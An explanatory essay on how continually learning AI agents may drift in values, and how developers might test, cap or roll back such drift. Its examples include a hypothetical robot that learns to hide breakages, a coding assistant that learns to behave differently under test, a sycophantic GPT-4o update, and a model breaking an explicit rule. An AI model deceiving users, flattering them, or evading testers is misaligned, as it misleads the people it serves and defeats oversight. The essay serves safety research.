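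A motive to spread a value doesn't guarantee that other agents will accept it. *Mind Viruses* (2026) planted ideas in one agent and checked whether others wrote them into their memory files. Benign ideas spread in all the models tested, while misaligned ones generally spread less easily and only in some models. The receiving models' own training may have protected them. Because people planted the ideas, the results show that shared memory can carry a value, but not how often agents would develop a harmful one and try to pass it on.

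### Value systematization

An agent could also change its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls one such process value systematization, in which an agent reinterprets its values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His main example is someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximizing welfare. Ngo compares utilitarianism to the theory of relativity because both give clear answers where earlier theories did not. Such reasoning has led people to care about animals, but an extreme version could also imply that everyone should be killed to end suffering.

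Suppose the kitchen robot values telling the family about breakages, keeping quiet at night and protecting keepsakes. It notices that all three spare the family distress, and adopts "minimize the family's distress" as its only value. This value fits everything the robot has done so far. But suppose hearing about a broken plate causes 4 units of distress and finding hidden pieces causes 10. If the family has a probability q of finding the pieces, hiding them causes an expected 10q units, so the robot will hide them whenever q is below 40%. In the training homes, the family always found the pieces, so the new value, like the old ones, led the robot to tell them about breakages.

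Omohundro predicted that agents would protect their goals. Such an agent might still accept this change if it saw the new value as a better description of what it had always wanted.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests several things that could make an agent reflect on its values:

- Its goals may conflict. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it can't be all three, and may decide to rank one above the others.
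- It may meet a case where people's preferences are unclear. The agent can't follow their wishes there without working out what they would endorse.
- Its picture of the world may change. An agent that values conscious welfare might come to believe that consciousness does not exist. It could keep valuing what people ordinarily call consciousness, attach the value to something else, or conclude that nothing matters.
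- Its developers may ask it to reflect, as part of alignment training.

For the third case, the post draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit. He concluded that a person's identity over time consists only of psychological continuity, so no sharp boundary separates one's future self from other people. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. A discovery about what exists changed his view of what to care about. An ontological crisis is similar, but in a crisis the agent loses the concept its goal depended on, whereas Parfit drew a moral conclusion.

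### Whether agents will question their main goals

Researchers disagree about how far this reflection would go. Some think an agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and that developers can train agents not to question their instructions. The post argues that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so even an agent trained only to be capable will learn to question goals. But it acknowledges that the agent may not question its highest goals.

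Planning alone might not lead the robot to question its highest goals. The robot can decide whether fetching a mop is worthwhile by checking whether it would help the family. If helping the family is its highest goal, it has nothing further to test that goal against, and it can plan well without trying to. But when two of its highest goals conflict, it must favour one of them to act at all. Conflicts and unclear cases are therefore more plausible triggers for questioning those goals than planning alone.

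The closest experiment looked at what agents write about themselves. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world with little water. Each character had a profile of its values, moral boundaries and goals. Once a character had gathered enough important memories, a prompt showed it the original and current profiles and let it revise the current one. In runs of 40 steps, five characters revised their profiles when the threshold for reflection was low, two when it was higher and one when it was highest. In a separate set of longer runs, characters added 111 moral boundaries, and 27 of these were about self-deception. One example was "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

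More opportunities to reflect led to more revisions, but the prompt had invited the characters to revise, and each threshold had only one run. Ng and colleagues also warn that a new profile does not show that the character's actions or the model's lasting preferences have changed. The results do not show characters replacing many values with one, so value systematization in language models remains a plausible prediction without direct experimental support.

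Even rare reflection could matter if agents save their conclusions. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance per session of talking itself into a strange new value. Without memory, the value disappears when the session ends, so about one session in a thousand is affected. If the robot saves its conclusions, there is a 63% chance that such a value will be in its notes after 1,000 sessions, and it may then affect every later session. A hundred robots that share their notes reach the same 63% chance after ten sessions each.

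### Anthropic's hope for reflective equilibrium

Anthropic encourages some of this reflection. In the constitution for its Claude models, it says it hopes Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium, which is philosophers' term for the state in which a person's principles and judgements about particular cases agree after the person has adjusted both. For Claude, this would mean examining its core values carefully and finding that it endorses them. Anthropic also asks Claude to say so if it comes to disagree with them.

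According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Anthropic appears to believe that values become more robust and extend better to new cases after substantial reflection. This is plausible. A robot that understands why the family wants to hear about breakages has a reason to report a cracked window too, and is harder to argue out of its honesty. Reflection before release could also reveal problems while developers can still respond to them.

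The worry is that nobody can predict where the reflection will end. People who start with similar intuitions become utilitarians, virtue ethicists or nihilists, and each may sincerely endorse the result. So Claude's endorsement would show that its values are consistent with one another, but not that people should welcome them. Asking Claude to report disagreement helps only if it stays honest as it reflects. The post describes value systematization as often desirable and even necessary, but calls for research on how to steer it. Until that research exists, the hope seems reasonable for a model whose conclusions people can read and reverse, but much riskier for a model that stores its conclusions where nobody can read or reverse them.

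### Remedies and what they cost

If agents keep their memories in ordinary language, people and monitoring programs can inspect what an agent has retained as well as what it has seen. This makes harmful changes easier to catch, though some will still be missed. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, using a language model to audit the notes reduced the spread of harmful goals from 71% of runs to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11% rather than zero because some agents passed the goal on through ordinary files. A rule like "always send visitors full access details" might also look harmless to an auditor. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could reproduce its personality by giving its files to a new agent.

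Readable memory may also limit what an agent can learn. Byrnes argues that no agent could invent whole new fields of knowledge, and then further fields based on those, if it held everything it had learned only in its context window. He thinks language models can't do this, but that if they could, they would need continual updates to their weights. If he is right, requiring readable memory would rule out the most ambitious research but have little effect on ordinary office work.

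Developers could also limit an agent's updates. Limiting the length of text updates is not enough, since one sentence can reverse an agent's behaviour. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, the GPT models immediately switched to the opposite kind of stock. A better limit would restrict what the agent may change. The robot could record where the glasses are but not rewrite its rules about what to tell whom. It would be slower to improve its own procedures, and the *SEABench* results suggest that this is a real loss. Assistants that could change themselves completed 47.2% of the selected tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects companies to keep their least limited agents mostly in-house and release tested snapshots, though competition from open-source developers could push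 them to release more.

Resets discard what an agent has learned and return it to an earlier state. The agent that solved 22 previously unsolved tasks with the help of its memory would have to start again. Resetting only part of an agent may not undo the change. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment in which restoring an agent's original description of itself, while keeping its memories, left its answers nearly as far from the baseline as before. The memories may have preserved the change, or the measure may have detected only the topics mentioned in the memories. If the model's weights are frozen, resetting both the description and the memories restores its original input and therefore its original behaviour. But if the agent has shared its notes, other copies may still have them.

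Stronger character training could instead keep an agent from adopting bad values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses the hope that deeply trained values would survive extensive reflection. But stronger training would also make the agent less flexible. GPT-5 mini's commitment to privacy already led it to break an explicit rule when comments in the code encouraged it to, and a stronger commitment could make a model refuse legitimate but unusual instructions more often. Menon and colleagues add that an agent highly resistant to drift may also resist correction.

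## Checking an agent that keeps changing

If an agent keeps learning from its work after a safety test, its users deal with a different version from the one tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. After release, it updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

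Over the next six months, CodeBot works with security researchers and becomes better at breaking into software as a side effect. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are professionals testing their own systems. Most of them are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns to give way more easily. It may also learn to be more careful when a question looks like a test. Nobody attacked CodeBot or intended these changes, but its safety results now apply to a version that is no longer in use.

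According to the post, frontier models do not yet learn this way on a large scale. The problem is milder for agents that learn by saving text, since developers can delete a harmful note.

Chan's talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* adds that current tests cost too much to repeat continually. She asks her audience to imagine every Fortune 500 company having a model that updates every minute, or half of all adults having an assistant that keeps learning about their lives. The second case would mean billions of versions to test. Running the same tests repeatedly could also teach a model to do well on those particular tests, especially if the results feed back into its learning.

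### What a clean test result covers

Suppose the kitchen robot's programmers put it through 3,000 independent scenes in which a plate breaks, and it tells the family every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

This is 5% when p is about 0.001, so the programmers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly the same limit. A rate just under that limit would still mean almost 1,000 hidden breakages in every million.

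The calculation is valid only if the scenes are independent. If the programmers made ten small variations on each of 300 scenes, the robot might treat all ten alike, and the limit would be closer to 1%. The scenes must also resemble the robot's real work. If one breakage in 10,000 happens in front of a toddler, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 randomly chosen scenes include no such case, so the robot could get every such case wrong without the programmers finding out.

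Even with a perfect set of scenes, the programmers learn only about the version of the robot they tested. After the next update, all 3,000 of their results are for an earlier version. Those results are still useful if the update changed little that matters, but the programmers need other evidence to know that.

### Survival over many updates

Suppose each update independently leaves the robot's honesty intact with probability 0.999, and nothing repairs it once it is lost. The chance that it survives 1,000 updates is

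$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

At Cursor's rate of one update every five hours, 1,000 updates take about seven months.

This figure is too pessimistic if developers repair some of the damage. If they noticed and reversed nine losses in ten, the chance of survival would be about 90%. The figure may also be too pessimistic because the risks of different updates are probably related. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the training method never harms honesty and a 10% chance that it has a 1% risk of destroying honesty with each update. The first update is as safe as before, but the chance that honesty survives 1,000 updates is now 90%. Early testing is especially informative in that case. If honesty survived the first 300 updates, the chance that the method is harmful would fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

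The 37% figure is too optimistic if updates become more dangerous over time. An agent that has moved far from its tested version may react to new training in ways nobody has seen, and its customers may keep pushing it in the same direction. A value can also survive every update while the concept it refers to changes.

Nobody knows whether 0.999 is the right number. To be 95% confident that fewer than one update in 1,000 destroys a value, developers would need to see about 3,000 independent updates in which no value was lost. At Cursor's rate, that would take more than a year and a half, and they would probably have changed the training method by then.

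### Drift that correction leaves behind

In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that repeated detection and correction can leave behind the drift that detectors miss. Suppose the robot's honesty weakens by 2% in each period, and its programmers catch and correct 90% of that. The remaining 0.2% stays. After 100 periods, the total loss is

$$1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 18\%$$

Without any correction it would have been 87%, so the tests helped a great deal. But the programmers might not notice the remaining 18%, because they have removed all the drift their tests could detect. The process selects for hidden drift, even without any intent to hide it.

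The argument works only if the tests keep missing the same drift. If each test had an independent 90% chance of catching any remaining drift, the programmers would probably find in the next period what they missed in this one, and the total would settle at about 0.2%. The missed drift must also go in roughly the same direction each period. If the directions were random, 100 steps of 0.2% would typically add up to only about 2%. A consistent direction is plausible for an agent like CodeBot, whose users nearly always want fewer refusals.

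A good reply to the argument is that drift becomes easier to see as it grows. A robot that hides one breakage in 500 may pass a short test, but a robot that hides one in five almost certainly won't. This doesn't help if the drift shows only in cases the test leaves out. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, found misaligned answers only when a prompt contained the right trigger. Developers can also change their tests, so that one catches what another misses.

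How programmers respond to a failed test also matters. Suppose 90 out of 100 candidate updates keep the robot honest, and a test passes 90% of the good updates and 10% of the bad ones. If the programmers discard every update that fails, they keep 81 good ones and 1 bad one, so about 99% of what they release is good. If they instead train each failed update until it passes, they may remove only the signs of dishonesty that the test detects. In the worst case, all 100 updates pass, including 10 that are still bad.

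Discarding an update is therefore safer than training it to pass the check, although the developers lose whatever else the system learned from it. Discarding works poorly if nearly all the candidate updates come from a method with the same undetected flaw, because the replacement will probably have that flaw too.

### Testing at intervals

Developers who test an agent regularly have to decide how often. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied this for Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. Zara's measured reliability changed even between batches when the company had released no update. Zhang and Esposito could not determine whether the company had changed a setting without logging it, the supplier had altered the underlying model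 without renaming it, or the candidates were different.

If this unexplained movement adds a variance of q each week, and P is the uncertainty just after a test, the result stops being informative about a change of size D after

$$s = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

weeks. The largest change around any of the company's releases was 0.20 standard deviations. With q at about 0.0074 and P at roughly 0.003, s is about five weeks. The estimate is very loose, with a 95% interval from one week to 21, and much of the movement came in a few jumps rather than steadily. It also concerns reliability in interviews, so nobody should adopt five weeks as a rule for testing honesty.

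The best interval also depends on costs. Under simplifying assumptions, it is

$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

where c is the cost of testing a batch and κ is how much uncertainty about the agent costs the company. If q quadruples, the company should test twice as often.

Regular tests can be misleading if the graders change. Two of Zara's reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches, which is more than Zara's total improvement of 0.53 over the period. When the stricter one joined, the raw scores flattened although the agent was still getting better. Checklist scores can also stay steady when people notice a decline. For a pre-release version of Zara, one reviewer's average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine checklist scores barely moved.

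*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh set. The fixed set makes versions comparable, while the fresh set can reveal failures in new situations. It also proposes a simple measure of change between two versions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here g is the type of outcome a version chooses for request x, such as answering it or referring it to a person. Suppose that, in 1,000 stored scenes, an update makes the robot hide 15 breakages it used to report and report 15 it used to hide. Its failure rate is unchanged, but D is 3%, and the programmers know which 30 scenes to examine. D would not count a scene in which the robot still reported the broken plate but began to blame the dog, because the type of outcome would be the same.

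Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether an agent behaves consistently when something irrelevant changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030. Developers can run this test without knowing the right answer, which is useful when people's preferences change. But the test checks only for consistency, so a robot that hid everything it broke, by day and by night, would pass.

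Developers also need to check whether their tests still predict what happens in real use. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that releases updates that pass offline tests and runs live experiments only on those that fail. The company no longer learns how passing updates would have done in an experiment, so it can't tell whether the tests still predict the results. The paper recommends running live experiments on a random share of the passing updates.

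### Testing with accumulated memories

A robot that has lived with a family for a year has notes, habits and perhaps weights that a new robot lacks. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that evaluators can't test a general-purpose agent after every change if it learns separately for each user. They propose sandboxes in which copies of an agent build up different experiences over many sessions. Evaluators could write the experiences themselves, simulate users who react to the agent, or let the agent choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would pause each copy's learning and test what it can do and how it tends to behave.

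The kitchen robot's programmers could, for instance, place one copy with a strict family, another with an untidy family and a third with a family that praises shortcuts. If only the third copy started hiding breakages, the programmers would learn to guard against the effects of that praise. Pacchiardi and colleagues would use records from such tests to train a program that forecasts how an agent will change, so that developers can step in early.

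Sandbox tests may fail to predict an agent's later behaviour for two reasons. Small differences in experience might grow until forecasts become useless, as in weather prediction. The agent might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, including a bad one that never appears in the sandbox. Even many good results therefore can't rule out a failure, though a single bad result proves that one is possible. Both problems come from the theory of dynamical systems, and nobody has yet measured how serious they are for real agents.

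The experiences may also be hard to make realistic. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Mallen's point that developers could make an artificial memory as large as a real one, but could hardly reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months. Suppose the robot's notes include an instruction never to mention the blue bowl. That makes sense if the robot once broke the bowl, the family argued about it and somebody asked the robot to drop the subject. A thousand invented notes might contain no such history, and then they would not test whether the robot had learned from it to keep quiet about breakages in general. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will be good enough for agents whose learning is stored as text and sufficiently limited.

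### Capping the distance from a tested version

Testing is easier if the agent can't drift far from the version that passed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a deployed model may drift and automatically re-evaluating it if it exceeds that limit. The hard part is choosing a measure of distance that tracks what matters.

For example, the office training that made the robot hide broken plates moved its weights for breakages and interruptions, w<sub>b</sub> and w<sub>i</sub>, from (2, 2) to (2, −4), a distance of 6. The weights that would have suited both jobs, (8, −4), were about 8.5 from the original weights. A cap of 7 would have allowed the harmful update and blocked the good one.

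*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) defines the limit by behaviour instead. Its method searches for a region of weights where every setting meets a chosen requirement, then moves any update that falls outside back to the region's edge. For the robot, one such region is a w<sub>b</sub> between 1 and 8 and a w<sub>i</sub> between −1.5 and 4. Telling the family is worth at least −0.5 anywhere in this region, and hiding the pieces is worth −1, so the robot always prefers to tell them. The office update to (2, −4) becomes (2, −1.5), which teaches the robot that interruptions are bad, though less strongly than the office staff would like. The region still excludes the good solution at (8, −4), because extending the box to include it would also let in (1, −4), where the robot would prefer to hide the pieces.

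Unlike replay and EWC, this method gives a guarantee that holds whatever data or training method produced the update. But Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it only on small image networks and on the final layers of larger models. In deep networks the calculated bounds become very loose, and the method may leave the early layers almost no room to change. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of cases used to define the requirement. If none of them included a laptop, the robot could learn to put laptops in the dishwasher without leaving the region.

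Outsiders may want to confirm that a developer has kept to its own limits on changing a model. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a developer can prove, without revealing the weights, that a released model differs from a trusted one only in permitted ways. Short proofs are possible only for changes with a simple structure, such as changes to a small number of weights. The proofs don't establish that the permitted changes keep the model's values intact.

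The Oxford post expresses the hope that developers will one day check the mechanisms behind a value directly. If they knew which 50 internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could inspect those features after every update and might notice damage before behaviour changed. The post says that tools for this do not exist yet. Such tools would also have to track features that move as the model learns, as the experiments with frozen probes showed.

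### Returning to an earlier version

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

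The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, developers need to test the combined update even when they have already tested every part.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked because the fault appeared within days and OpenAI still had a version without it. If the kitchen robot's honesty had begun to decline 40 versions ago, restoring last week's version would not fix it.

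Developers can prepare for slow drift by keeping both old and recent versions of the agent. If the agent permanently lost a value at some point across 1,000 saved versions, they can find the first bad version in about ten rounds of testing by halving the range each time. Restoring the version before it would discard everything useful the agent had learned since, and would not undo the agent's past actions. To reduce that loss, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that systems pause or reverse their learning as soon as their behaviour becomes hard to predict.

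### What developers say they do

In May 2025, after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when live tests with users looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These commitments cover separate releases rather than a model that learns continuously.

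Cursor's 2026 account comes closer to continual learning. Jackson and colleagues write that each new version of Composer must show no significant regressions on the company's test suites, including CursorBench. They mention no test for honesty or any other value.

A check for significant regressions can let small losses build up. Suppose a company compares each version only with the one before and ignores any drop of less than 1 point. Fifty updates that each lowered the score by half a point would all pass, and the model would end up 25 points worse. If the company also compared every new version with a fixed older one, it would detect the decline by the second update.
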